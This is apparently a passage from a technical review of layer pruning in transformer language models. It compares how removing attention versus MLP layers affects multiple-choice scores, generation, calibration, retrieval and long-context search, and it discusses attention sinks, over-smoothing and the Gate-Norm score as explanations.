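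A longer residual stream lowers the score of any given update, so Qwen-3's fairly level scores across depth need an explanation. Its late attention layers may add larger updates than those in Llama, or its stream may grow less. Neither would prove that the model needs those layers more, because the score doesn't take predictions into account. Still, apart from the first layer, the scores in Qwen-3 give a weaker reason to call early attention more important than late attention. The block-removal results for Qwen2.5-7B also weaken the case for early attention, since the removed blocks came mostly from the early and middle parts of the model.

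*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to factual recall than MLP layers do at the last token of the subject. Geva and colleagues had found that MLP layers supply the facts at that position. The 2025 study measured how much each component contributed to the right answer, then checked the result by blocking the output of whole attention or MLP layers.

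This agrees with the two-phase account about when attention matters, but not about how attention and MLP layers divide the work. If a Qwen model relies heavily on its early attention layers to recall a fact, those layers do more than supply context for the MLP layers to process. Results from Llama models about which layers gather context and which process it may therefore not apply to Qwen, even where both families can work without their later attention layers.

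## Which abilities fail first when attention layers are removed?

When a model loses attention layers, its ability to write code fails early, and its free-text answers get worse well before its multiple-choice accuracy does. Without 8 of its 32 attention layers, Mistral-7B-Instruct still answers multiple-choice questions as well as the full model, but it writes almost no working programs. Whether removing a layer appears to harm a model therefore depends on the test, and multiple-choice tests are unusually insensitive to the damage.

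### Why multiple-choice questions are lenient

On a multiple-choice question, the model only has to rank a few given answers. Suppose the intact model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 40%, 10%, 5% and 5%, and A is right. If removing layers makes each probability 100 times smaller, A still ranks first and the model's answer counts as correct, although it would almost certainly write something other than these letters if it answered freely. Most of these questions are short, so the model has little text to search. And because it writes nothing, it never has to continue from its own mistakes.

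In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared multiple-choice questions with tasks where the model has to write its answer. They used the method from their 2024 work to drop 8 attention layers or 8 MLP layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, without retraining it.

| Task | Intact | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
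| Multiple choice (average of five tasks) | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 16.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 4.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without the attention layers, the model lost a quarter of its score on factual questions and mathematics, two fifths on stories, and nearly all of it on code. The HumanEval result is weak evidence, because 4.9% is only 8 of the benchmark's 164 problems.

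NQ-Open and MMLU both test knowledge, but NQ-Open requires the model to produce the answer, while MMLU, one of the five multiple-choice tasks, lists it among four options. The NQ-Open score fell from 27.9 to 20.9, while MMLU's fell only from 62.1 to 62.0. The two tests cover different facts, but a gap this large suggests that much of the damage doesn't show up in multiple-choice scores.

Removing MLP layers was still worse on every task except HumanEval, where both cuts reduced the score to zero. The usual order therefore holds for writing too, although the 8 MLP layers have more than four times as many parameters as the 8 attention layers. Removing MLP layers lowered the multiple-choice score by 5 points here, compared with 17 for the original Mistral-7B in the group's 2024 main table. The model version and the tasks differ, but the gap is another reason not to rely on the 17-point figure.

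### Right answers with the wrong confidence

Multiple-choice accuracy can also miss damage, because it depends only on which option the model ranks highest. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* examines calibration and the faithfulness of explanations in five models with up to 16 attention layers removed. Its eight datasets cover question answering, the sentiment of short texts, and whether one text supports another.

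A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70%. To measure this, the researchers sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model answers half of the questions with 90% confidence but gets only 70% of them right, and answers the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1. If removing layers changes the model's confidence but not its top choice, this error changes while accuracy stays the same.

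With 8 attention layers removed, accuracy changed by less than 6 points in 33 of the 40 model-dataset combinations. Over the whole range of removals, calibration got worse in 31 of the 40. Most of the exceptions came from the two Qwen-3 models, whose calibration improved on the sentiment tasks. The researchers suggest that confidence and accuracy fell together in those cases, which narrowed the gap between them.

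Some of the stable accuracy figures mean little. Before any layers were removed, Llama-2-7B scored 49.4% on SST-2, a two-option sentiment test. That is no better than guessing, so there was no ability for layer removal to damage. On another two-option sentiment test, its accuracy rose from 62.3% to 78.0% when one layer was removed. That rise more likely came from a change in how often the model chose each label than from a better understanding of the texts.

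The explanations in this study are rankings of the input's tokens by how much each contributed to the answer. They come from LIME and Kernel SHAP, two methods that alter the input repeatedly and observe how the output changes. An explanation is faithful if the tokens it ranks highest are the ones the model relied on. The researchers measured this in two ways, using the top 10% to 50% of tokens:

comprehensiveness = average of (confidence on the full input − confidence without the top tokens)

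sufficiency = average of (confidence on the full input − confidence with only the top tokens)

A faithful explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the important tokens lowers confidence, and low sufficiency, because those tokens alone nearly maintain it.

The researchers found that explanations became less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method. For Llama-2-7B on BoolQ, removing 8 attention layers lowered accuracy only from 77.7% to 76.5%, but comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, fell from 0.28 to 0.11 with LIME. Comprehensiveness can also fluctuate widely. For Llama-3-8B on the same dataset, it dropped from 0.38 to 0.09 after one layer was removed and was back at 0.34 after four, while accuracy barely changed.

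The calibration result is more convincing than the one on explanations, because lower confidence alone can reduce comprehensiveness. Suppose a model's confidence falls from 90% to 50% when the important tokens are removed, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.4. If a shortened model starts at 60% and falls to the same 50%, its comprehensiveness is only 0.1, even if its explanation identifies the important tokens equally well. The researchers acknowledge this problem. Sufficiency also fell in many cases, which alone would count as an improvement.

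Both results could occur even if late attention had no special role, because a small disturbance to the logits from almost any source could change the model's confidence without changing its answer. The study didn't test removing MLP layers, so it can't show whether that would have harmed calibration more.

### When the model has to write its answer

He and colleagues trace the failures in writing to the step that turns logits into probabilities. They show that, for small changes, the KL divergence between the intact and shortened models' predictions is roughly:

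KL divergence ≈ variance of the changes in the logits ÷ (2 × temperature²)

The variance weights each token by its original probability. The temperature controls how evenly the model chooses among tokens, and is normally 1. If a removal raises every logit by the same amount, the variance is zero and the predictions don't change. But if two tokens each have a probability of about 50%, and a removal raises one logit by 1 and lowers the other by 1, their probabilities become about 88% and 12%. This changes what the model is likely to write, but it barely changes the direction of the whole logit vector, because a Qwen model has more than 150,000 logits.

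When He and colleagues dropped single layers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the residual stream and the logits mostly kept their direction, while the probabilities shifted considerably. They say that converting logits to probabilities amplifies the damage. However, the conversion never changes the order of the tokens, so it can't make a model that always writes its most probable token choose a different one. A simpler reading is that the angle between logit vectors, like the importance score, misses small changes that matter a lot.

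The same analysis helps explain why multiple-choice scores hold up. On the multiple-choice prompts He and colleagues examined, the option letters were usually not among the model's most probable tokens. Removing 8 attention layers changed the probabilities of the top tokens a lot but those of the letters much less, and the same letter often remained the most probable option.

An error can also affect the rest of a model's answer, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. If each token carries a 1% risk of a fatal mistake, a 5-token answer has a 95% chance of avoiding one, but a 200-token program has only a 13% chance. He et al. gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a problem about a girl who sells 48 clips in one month and half as many in the next. With 4 attention layers removed, the model still worked out the correct total of 72, but with 8 removed, its answer turned into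 nonsense and long strings of digits within the first sentence. The 8-layer removal changed the model's output much less at the first token than at later ones.

Accumulating errors probably explain much of the failure on code, where one wrong name or bracket can ruin a program. They can't explain everything, because Mistral lost the same share of its score on NQ-Open, where answers are usually a few words, as on GSM8K, where it writes out several steps. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's arithmetic result is further evidence of this, since Llemma without late attention failed at sums with very short answers.

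Mistral still solved 36.2% of the GSM8K problems with 8 attention layers removed, so it must have kept some ability to calculate. But He and colleagues may have left some of the topmost attention layers in place, whereas Ben-Artzy and Schwartz removed them all. Arithmetic may depend on a few late attention layers rather than on all of them, but testing this would require making both kinds of cut in the same model.

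### Removing whole blocks

Removing whole blocks reveals a similar contrast between question answering and other abilities, but it can't show whether the attention or the MLP layers are responsible. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed runs of consecutive blocks from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They chose the run whose input and output were closest in angle at the last token, then briefly trained most of the shortened models on C4, a large collection of web text, to repair the damage.

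MMLU accuracy stayed almost flat up to a threshold and then fell sharply to the level of guessing. The threshold came at about 45–55% of the blocks for the Llama-2 models, 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. Meanwhile, the healed models' next-token loss on C4 rose slowly and steadily with each block removed, without a jump at these thresholds. (Without healing, the loss did jump, at about the same points as the accuracy.)

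Below the threshold, the model's predictions gradually get worse, but MMLU accuracy doesn't show it. Above the threshold, a healed model may predict web text nearly as well as before yet do no better than guessing on exam questions, as Llama-2-70B did at 60% removal.

Healing also made the exact choice of blocks less important. Gromov and colleagues tried removing the deepest blocks, except for the final one. This worked badly without healing, but with healing it worked almost as well as the angle method. They conclude that healing mainly repaired the mismatch where the remaining blocks met, rather than teaching the model new facts.

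Gromov and colleagues then tested whether pruning mainly harms reasoning or the writing of long answers. Llama-2-70B's scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell with any amount of removal. Its score on a version of MMLU that asks for written reasoning before the answer (chain of thought) stayed flat over a range of removals, much as its score on ordinary MMLU did. They conclude that deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge, and that small errors don't necessarily build up when the model writes many tokens.

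The chain-of-thought result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the intact model scored only about 43% with chain-of-thought, compared with 69% when it answered directly. Its written reasoning wasn't helping, so errors in that reasoning may have had little effect on its score. HellaSwag shows that scores can fall even on a multiple-choice test. The options are whole sentence endings, so the result depends on the probabilities of many tokens rather than of a single letter.

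The fall in HellaSwag scores is probably weak evidence about attention. When He and colleagues (2024) removed 32 attention layers from Llama-2-70B, its average score over eight tasks, including HellaSwag, hardly changed. The scores may fall because MLP layers are removed along with the attention layers.

Later work on removing whole blocks finds that even small cuts harm reasoning. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) examines test-time scaling, in which a model does more computation on each question to improve its answers. Removing very few layers could eliminate this benefit, especially when the extra computation was longer reasoning, while scores on knowledge tasks stayed stable. The shortened models fell into loops and reflected less on their own reasoning, and a small amount of further training did little to help.

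*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that, across several model families, further training greatly improved classification but did not fully restore written reasoning. The shortened models struggled with arithmetic and keeping track of parentheses, so the damage went beyond clumsy or repetitive text. Matching a closing parenthesis requires information about earlier tokens, so it plausibly needs attention. Removing only the attention layers from the same blocks would test this.

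### Condensing a text into one vector

The usual order reverses in E5-Mistral, a version of Mistral-7B trained as a dense retriever. Such a model turns each query and document into a vector and retrieves documents whose vectors are close to the query's. E5-Mistral takes the vector from the last token's final state, so all the relevant information in the text has to reach that position.

*Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* reports how well language models perform on 13 search datasets after some of their layers are removed. Scores measure how well a model ranks its top ten documents, with 100 being perfect. Lucky guesses add almost nothing to a score because each dataset has thousands or millions of documents. The table compares removing layers from E5-Mistral after its search training with removing them from the original Mistral-7B before that training.

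| Removed | E5-Mistral, cut after training | Mistral-7B, cut before training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| 8 attention layers | 54.3 | 53.8 |
| 16 attention layers | 2.7 | 53.7 |
| 8 MLP layers | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| 16 MLP layers | 24.7 | 55.3 |
| 8 whole blocks | 23.8 | 54.5 |
| 16 whole blocks | 12.9 | 52.6 |

After 16 attention layers were removed, E5-Mistral scored below 1 on six of the 13 datasets. On Quora, which involves finding duplicate questions, its score fell from 89.3 to 0.6. Removing 16 MLP layers instead lowered the Quora score only to 66.0.

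This collapse exaggerates the difference between retrieval and other tasks, because removing 16 of Mistral-7B's 32 attention layers also does severe damage on other tasks. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, the same cut reduced the model's BoolQ accuracy from 83.6% to 50.1%. The results for 8 layers are a fairer comparison. Removing 8 attention layers lowered the retrieval score by 4.8 points, while removing 8 MLP layers lowered it by 1.9.

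E5-Mistral also did better without 16 whole blocks than without 16 attention layers alone, although removing a block removes its attention layer too. This is probably because scoring blocks led to removals at different depths than scoring attention layers did. Alternatively, MLP layers may do harm when they run without the attention output they normally process.

Training after the cut repaired most of the damage. In Mistral-7B, the difference between removing 16 attention layers and removing 16 MLP layers shrank to 1.6 points. The near-zero scores must therefore have come largely from the remaining layers not having been trained to work without the 16 attention layers, rather than from the task requiring those layers.

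Removing attention layers still hurt more than removing MLP layers in every model trained after the cut, though the difference was smaller. Llama-3-8B averaged 48.9 with 16 attention layers removed and 54.3 with 16 MLP layers removed. The gap was 8.3 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 6.4 for the 3-billion-parameter version and 1.8 for the 7-billion-parameter version. Even after training, ModernBERT-base, a much smaller model that reads text in both directions, scored 0.1 without the attention layers and 34.5 without the MLP layers.

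These results are the best evidence so far that a task needs late attention layers to route information. Pruning by importance score removes mainly later attention layers from Mistral and E5-Mistral, and even training can't fully make up for their loss. The researchers suggest that predicting the next token often requires only nearby information, whereas a search vector has to combine information from the whole text.

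They also compared models that use the last token's state with models that average all tokens' states. In their examples, a last-token model with some attention layers removed could no longer distinguish a relevant document from an irrelevant one, while an averaging model did better. This fits the routing explanation, because averaging combines information from every position without attention. However, the comparison is only a case study of a few texts, and the models may differ in other ways.

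### Finding a detail in a long text

Finding one fact in a long document should be an even clearer test of late attention, but there is little evidence from removing whole attention layers. *SEAL* (2025) removes single attention heads from LongChat-7B, a model built for long inputs, and tests whether it can still find a number of up to five digits in a long text. Removing one head changed accuracy by about 20% or more in some cases. Many models lose far less than that on multiple-choice tests when several whole attention layers are removed.

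Some of these removals improved accuracy, so some heads seem to interfere with the search, and a large change doesn't always mean that the head is necessary for the task. But the effect depends strongly on which head is missing, so a uniform small error is an unlikely explanation.

*AttentionRetriever* (2026) measures whether each attention layer focuses on the paragraphs of a long document that are relevant to a question. Only certain layers did so accurately, and most were in the second half of the model. The importance score usually selects layers from the same region in Llama and Mistral. The measurement uses only attention scores, so it doesn't show whether the model needs these layers.

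*Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) comes closer to settling this. It sets the query and key weights of one attention layer at a time to zero and measures the drop in average accuracy on three long-range retrieval tests. Every earlier position then gets the same attention score, so each head averages over the text. The layer still moves information but can no longer select which positions it comes from. A large drop therefore shows that the model needs the layer to attend to particular positions, not just to produce some output. The test can still miss layers that do the same work as each other, because it disables only one at a time.

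Long-context search may not need full attention in every layer. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) describes a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that keeps full attention in only a quarter of its layers and still finds a short passage in texts of up to 65,536 tokens almost perfectly. The researchers replaced attention in the other layers with a mechanism that uses less compute but still carries information between tokens, then trained the model. The result therefore doesn't show that a model could do the same with those layers deleted.

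Dropping 4, 8 and 12 attention layers from one model and testing retrieval at several text lengths would help distinguish the two explanations. If removing layers causes only a small general error, the retrieval score should fall even when the fact is a few words away. If the model has lost the layers that fetch distant information, it should still find nearby facts and fail mainly on distant ones.

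## Why can late attention layers be removed at so little cost?

Late attention layers add little to the residual stream compared with what it already contains, so removing one leaves the stream almost unchanged. They add little partly because many of their heads attend mostly to the first token, which contributes almost nothing to the heads' output. Researchers have also proposed that token representations become too similar in late layers for attention to matter, and that training switches some attention layers off. The evidence for these two proposals is weaker, and some of it conflicts with findings about attention to the first token.

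According to all these explanations, the removed layers do almost nothing. Removing a layer can also seem harmless because other layers compensate for its absence, which a later chapter examines.

### Small updates to a long stream

In *Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs*, Saikumar and Varghese (2025) measured how much attention adds at each depth of the first-generation LLaMA-13B, which has 40 blocks. For each attention layer, they summed the lengths of its output vectors over all tokens in a sample of text, then divided by the summed lengths of the residual-stream vectors entering the layer.

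| Attention layer | Output length ÷ stream length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 2–4 | 0.4–0.5 |
| 5–16 | about 0.3 |
| 23–40 | below 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.08 |

The first attention layer adds a vector longer than the residual stream, while the last adds one less than a tenth as long as the stream at that point, which can change the stream's direction by at most about five degrees.

The stream grows with depth, so this ratio would fall even if attention outputs stayed the same length. Fivefold growth in the stream would lower the ratio from 0.4 to 0.08, which is most of the decline after the first layer.

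Saikumar and Varghese instead conclude that the late layers' outputs shrink to almost nothing. They argue that if the stream points the same way before and after a layer, the layer's output must be zero. This doesn't follow, because the stream's direction also stays nearly the same if the output is short relative to the stream or points the same way as the stream. To show that the outputs shrink, they would need to report their lengths.

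Small updates can also add up. Suppose 16 late attention layers each add an output one tenth as long as the stream. If these outputs are at right angles to one another, their sum is √16 × 0.1 = 0.4 times as long as the stream. If they all point the same way, it is 1.6 times as long. The small size of each update explains why a model can lose any one of these layers, but not why it can lose many at once. In LLaMA-13B, removing 16 attention layers raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.1 to 6.9 or 8.6, depending on how Saikumar and Varghese chose the layers. Removing more layers raised it sharply.

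### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the head always has to attend to something. In many models, every text starts with a marker that has no content of its own. When a head has nothing useful to retrieve, it can put most of its weight on this marker, which researchers then call an attention sink.

Suppose the marker's value vector is zero and all other tokens' value vectors have length 10. A head that puts 95% of its weight on the marker and 5% on one other token produces a vector of length 0.5. If all the heads in a layer do this, the layer's output is close to zero. Deleting the layer then changes little, and later layers still get familiar inputs.

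Sok and colleagues tested whether attention heads that attend strongly to the first token can be removed without hurting accuracy. They gave each head a sink score, the average attention weight that the first token receives from all positions. On MMLU questions, sink scores were highest in the late layers of Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a single high-scoring head left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged, while removing a low-scoring head sometimes lowered it.

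The pattern was less consistent in the early layers. Some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B had high sink scores, yet removing their heads sometimes did harm. In the other two models, early heads had low scores, but removing them usually did little harm. Removing one head is also a lenient test, since Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and even Gemma-3-4B has 272.

Removing many high-scoring heads together is more informative. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy over eight multiple-choice tasks fell by less than one point in both Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. At 25%, it fell by 2.2 points in Gemma-3-12B and 4.2 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Two methods that rank parts of the model by the size of their weights or activations did worse on all four models.

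*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) examines why a head would use the first token to switch itself off. A head could instead produce zero by averaging several tokens whose value vectors cancel out, but this is impossible if the vectors all point partly in one shared direction. For example, every weighted average of (3, 1) and (2, −1) has a first number between 2 and 3, so it can't be zero. A token could also attend only to itself and have a value vector of zero, but then later tokens couldn't copy anything from it through that head.

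Under these conditions, Súkeník and colleagues prove that attending fully to the first token is the only way to switch a head off completely. They also checked the main geometric condition in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B. In the middle layers, the first token's vector always pointed away from the other tokens' vectors, which must therefore share a direction. The proof assumes that the first token has a value of zero and covers an idealised single-head model on a simple copying task. The proof shows why sinks are useful but doesn't establish that ordinary training must produce them.

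A head can also stop moving information between positions and still produce a nonzero output. In diagonal attention, each token attends to itself, so the head transforms the token's own content as an MLP layer would. Súkeník and colleagues found that 9.5% of the heads in Gemma-7B, 6% in GPT-2 medium and 0.6% in Llama-3.1-8B put at least 40% of their attention on the current token. A model may need such a head even though it moves little information.

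Sinks may be more common than diagonal attention because they need smaller weights, and training usually penalises large ones. A sink only has to direct every query to the same key, while diagonal attention has to match each token to itself and distinguish it from all the others. In the simplest case that Súkeník and colleagues analyse, with n unrelated tokens, the penalty on the query and key weights grows with √n for a sink and with n for diagonal attention, so with 100 tokens it is ten times as large for diagonal attention.

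A head can attend mainly to the first token and still be necessary. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 0.6% of heads with diagonal attention make up more than a tenth of all heads that aren't sinks, so over 90% of the model's heads are sinks, defined as heads that put more than about 40% of their attention on the first token. The model couldn't lose nearly that many heads, so some of them must do useful work with the rest of their attention.

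Neither study explains why sinks are concentrated in late layers. Sok and colleagues suggest that, by then, the model's representation of what the text means is largely settled and its attention heads have little left to retrieve. That would fit the two-phase account, but they acknowledge that they have not derived the pattern from theory.

### Over-smoothing

If all the tokens in a text have nearly the same vector, it hardly matters which of them a head attends to. Let c be the part that all the token vectors share, and dⱼ the part specific to token j, so that xⱼ = c + dⱼ. A head gives token j a weight of aⱼ and multiplies its vector by a matrix W, which combines the value and output matrices. Leaving out normalisation, its output is:

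output = Σ aⱼ W xⱼ = W c + Σ aⱼ W dⱼ

The attention weights add up to one, so the first term, W c, doesn't depend on them. If the differences dⱼ are small, the output is almost the same whatever the head attends to.

Suppose two tokens have vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and W leaves vectors unchanged. Attending only to the first token gives (10, 1), attending only to the second gives (10, −1), and attending equally to both gives (10, 0). These outputs are nearly the same. With less similar tokens, such as (10, 0) and (0, 10), the output would depend far more on the attention weights.

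Averaging also makes the tokens more alike. If both tokens receive the output (10, 0), their streams become (20, 1) and (20, −1), and their cosine similarity rises from 0.98 to 0.995. Researchers call this over-smoothing when it continues over many layers. Tyukin and colleagues cite it as background to their finding that deeper layers change the stream less.

*High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* attributes the lower importance of attention in high layers to over-smoothing, in which token vectors become nearly parallel. It argues that such vectors produce nearly equal attention scores, so each head averages over the text. This holds if the vectors are close enough to parallel, but a cosine similarity of 0.98 may not be enough. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) are that similar, but a head could easily tell them apart if its queries and keys greatly amplified the second number. The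 paper supports its argument with the low importance scores of late blocks, which could have other causes.

Its main experiment is a better test of the explanation. The researchers removed the query and key matrices from the top eight attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so that each token received only its own value vector, multiplied by a scaling factor α:

new stream = x + α W x

Setting α to 0 drops the layer. If the tokens were nearly identical, each token's own value would be close to the average over all tokens, so α = 1 should roughly reproduce the original layer. The researchers compared α = 1 with values chosen separately for each layer to minimise perplexity.

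| Llama-3.1-8B | Six multiple-choice tasks | Five tasks with written answers | GSM8K alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 65.6 | 43.1 | 49.7 |
| α = 1 in all eight layers | 60.4 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| α chosen for each layer | 64.0 | 31.1 | 36.2 |

With α = 1, the model almost completely lost its ability to write correct answers. From the top layer down, the best values of α were 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0. In Llama-3.1-70B, all eight were 0.2 or lower. For most of these layers, leaving out the attention output entirely was therefore the best setting or close to it.

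The paper attributes the need for rescaling to averaging, which changes the length of vectors. But averaging nearly identical vectors hardly shortens them, so the low values of α are evidence against over-smoothing as the main explanation. Attention sinks fit these values better, because if late heads normally put most of their attention on a token that contributes nothing, their outputs are short, and α = 1 replaces them with much longer ones. The top layer is an exception, perhaps because it does more to transform the current token.

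Súkeník and colleagues provide further evidence that sinks reduce over-smoothing. They measured how similar token vectors were in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT-2 XL and Mistral-7B. Replacing each head's attention with an equal weighting of all available tokens made the vectors much more alike. With Llama-3-8B's own attention weights, a typical head made them only slightly more alike. Training may therefore favour sinks partly because they keep tokens distinct. On this view, over-smoothing is mainly a problem that late heads avoid, rather than the reason their output is small.

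### Finding suppressed layers from their weights

Saikumar and Varghese propose the attention suppression hypothesis, according to which some deep attention layers learn during training to produce almost no output. They say this leaves a trace in the layers' query and key matrices, so one can find the suppressed layers without running any text through the model. Earlier chapters referred to their method as GatePrune, but they call it Gate-Norm. Its score for a layer is:

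gate norm = ‖W_Q W_Kᵀ‖

Gate-Norm scores each attention layer by multiplying its query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, and taking the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the product. It then removes the layers with the lowest scores.

The reasoning behind the score is that if the product of the matrices is small, all attention scores are close to zero, so each head gives nearly equal weight to every token. Every position then receives almost the same average vector, u. Saikumar and Varghese subtract u from all positions, show that the remainder is small, and conclude that the layer barely changes the residual stream.

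The subtraction removes the average vector u, which may matter. If u is (10, 0), the layer adds (10, 0) at every position even when its gate norm is zero, and deleting the layer removes that vector. A low gate norm therefore shows that a layer can't attend selectively to tokens, but not that its output is small. Equal attention to all tokens is the opposite of a sink. Sinks might still have low gate norms, because directing every query to one key can take just one direction in the query-key product, but neither study tests this.

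Gate-Norm nevertheless works about as well as the importance score. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text after Saikumar and Varghese removed 13 of 40 attention layers.

| Model | Intact | Gate-Norm | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 5.1 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.9 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Removing 16 layers with Gate-Norm lowered average accuracy over seven multiple-choice tasks from 67.8% to 66.6% in the first model and 66.4% in the second. Computing the scores took about 0.3 seconds on one graphics processor.

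The gate norm and the importance score both choose mostly late layers. When removing 16 layers, they agreed on 12 in LLaMA-13B and 14 in Llama-2-13B. The importance score selected layers 25–40 in LLaMA-13B and layers 24–39 in Llama-2-13B, so removing the last 16 layers would have matched its choices even better, with 16 and 15 layers in common. Saikumar and Varghese didn't test this simple rule. The gate norm may therefore indicate little beyond a layer's depth, and its agreement with the importance score may be only weak evidence that suppression leaves a trace in the weights.

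They also examined only fully trained models, so their results can't show whether late attention layers became weaker during training or were weak from the start.

### Is the redundancy learned or built in?

He and colleagues tracked the redundancy in MAP-Neo-7B, whose developers released copies saved throughout training, by computing importance scores after every 500 billion training tokens. Attention layers scored lower than MLP layers at every stage. The MLP scores rose gradually, while the attention scores changed much more slowly.

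If training gradually suppressed attention, attention scores should start high and then fall. He and colleagues report no such fall, though the suppression could have happened before the first saved copy of the model. In the 2026 version of their study, they report that attention layers are already redundant in randomly initialised models, before any training. They attribute this redundancy to sparse attention patterns (such as attention sinks), over-smoothed token vectors and the small size of attention outputs.

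An untrained model can't do any task, so calling its attention layers redundant can only mean that they barely change the residual stream. One plausible reason is that attention averages value vectors across positions. Untrained heads tend to spread their attention fairly evenly, and the average of n unrelated vectors of equal length is only 1/√n times as long as each one. At the hundredth token, the average is a tenth as long as a single value vector. MLP layers don't average over positions, so their outputs don't shrink in this way.

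In contrast, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers*, trace redundancy to training. They measured whether different layers attend to the same tokens:

similarity = 1 − ½ × sum of the absolute differences between the two heads' attention weights

The similarity between two attention heads is an average over all positions in a text. If one head divides its attention 80% to 20% between two tokens at a given position and another divides it 60% to 40%, their similarity there is 0.8. In a BERT model with 24 layers, the best-matching heads in neighbouring layers had a similarity of about 0.8, and most heads had a match of at least about 0.6 in the layer before.

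Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved that the attention scores of two randomly initialised heads should differ substantially, even when both heads receive the same input. They also trained one small BERT model on Wikipedia and another on random data. The model trained on Wikipedia had more similar attention patterns across layers, whether they tested on Wikipedia or random data. They conclude that the similarity comes from training on natural language.

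These findings are compatible because a layer's attention pattern doesn't determine what the layer adds to the residual stream, or how much. Two layers can attend to the same tokens but retrieve different information from them, and both can add large updates. A layer can also have a unique attention pattern but add almost nothing.

| Study | What counts as redundancy | Before training |
|---|---|---|
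| He and colleagues | The layer barely changes the stream | Present |
| Saikumar and Varghese | The layer's output is small, or its gate norm is low | Not measured |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | Layers attend to the same tokens | Low |

Bhojanapalli and colleagues used their finding to build Reuse Transformers, in which some layers copy their attention weights from earlier layers. These models matched or outperformed standard ones on benchmarks. The copying layers still computed their own value vectors and moved information between tokens, so the results don't show that a model could work without those layers.

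*Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (2020), a study of translation models, suggests that training determines which layers matter. Most of the important components were identifiable after three or four passes through the training data, but not in the untrained model. The architecture may therefore make attention updates small from the start, with training then determining which attention layers the model depends on. The only remaining conflict is between He and colleagues' results and the suppression hypothesis. Tracking the lengths of attention outputs from initialisation through the first few billion training tokens would help resolve it.

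### Layers that matter only on some inputs

A layer that does nothing on most inputs may still be essential on a few. Suppose an attention layer leaves the stream unchanged at 999 tokens out of 1,000 but turns it by 90 degrees at the other one. Its average importance score is 0.001. A layer that makes a small, useless change at every token could score 0.003, so removing layers with the lowest scores first would remove the occasionally essential layer before the useless one.

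Benchmarks can also fail to reveal the damage. If a model needs a layer for one question in 1,000, removing that layer lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. He and colleagues computed their importance scores on about 524,000 tokens, so a situation that arises once in a million tokens probably never occurred in their sample.

Individual heads switch on and off within a text. Súkeník and colleagues describe heads that are inactive at most tokens but, at the end of a word, collect information from that word's earlier tokens. They found such heads in trained models. If one of these heads attends fully to the first token at 95% of positions, its sink score is at least 0.95, but the model may still need it at the other 5%.

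Sok and colleagues found that heads with high sink scores, especially in deep layers, kept much of their attention on the first token as texts became longer, so the high scores aren't just a product of short test questions. But the scores are averages, so a head with a high score could still be briefly active at a few important tokens.

Attention heads that seem idle on one task may matter on another. Sok and colleagues calculated sink scores on MMLU questions. In Qwen3-4B, removing the 12.5% of heads with the highest scores lowered MMLU accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.0%, but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 86.1% to 31.7%. The effect depends strongly on the model, since Gemma-3-12B kept 93% of its GSM8K accuracy when the same share of heads was removed.

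In the rescaling experiment, the effect also varied by task. Without normal attention in its top eight layers, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.6 points on multiple-choice tasks, but its score on one code-completion test fell from 68.7 to 14.5. Liu and colleagues also found that skipping heads or MLP layers in Gemma-2-2B reduced performance by different amounts on mathematics and code.

Small errors that build up as a model generates text could explain some of these losses, even if the removed heads have no special role in mathematics or code. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to find the tokens where a mostly inactive attention layer makes its largest updates, then remove the layer only at those tokens. No published study seems to have done this.

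## Why does removing an MLP layer usually do more damage?

Removing an MLP layer takes a computation out of the model, but it also does harm in other ways. The last MLP layer helps turn the residual stream into a prediction, and one or two early ones write very large, nearly constant values that attention heads throughout the model rely on. Models can often lose several of the MLP layers in between with little damage. The greater damage from removing MLP layers therefore shows that a trained model depends more on them than on its attention layers, but not that they do all the computing.

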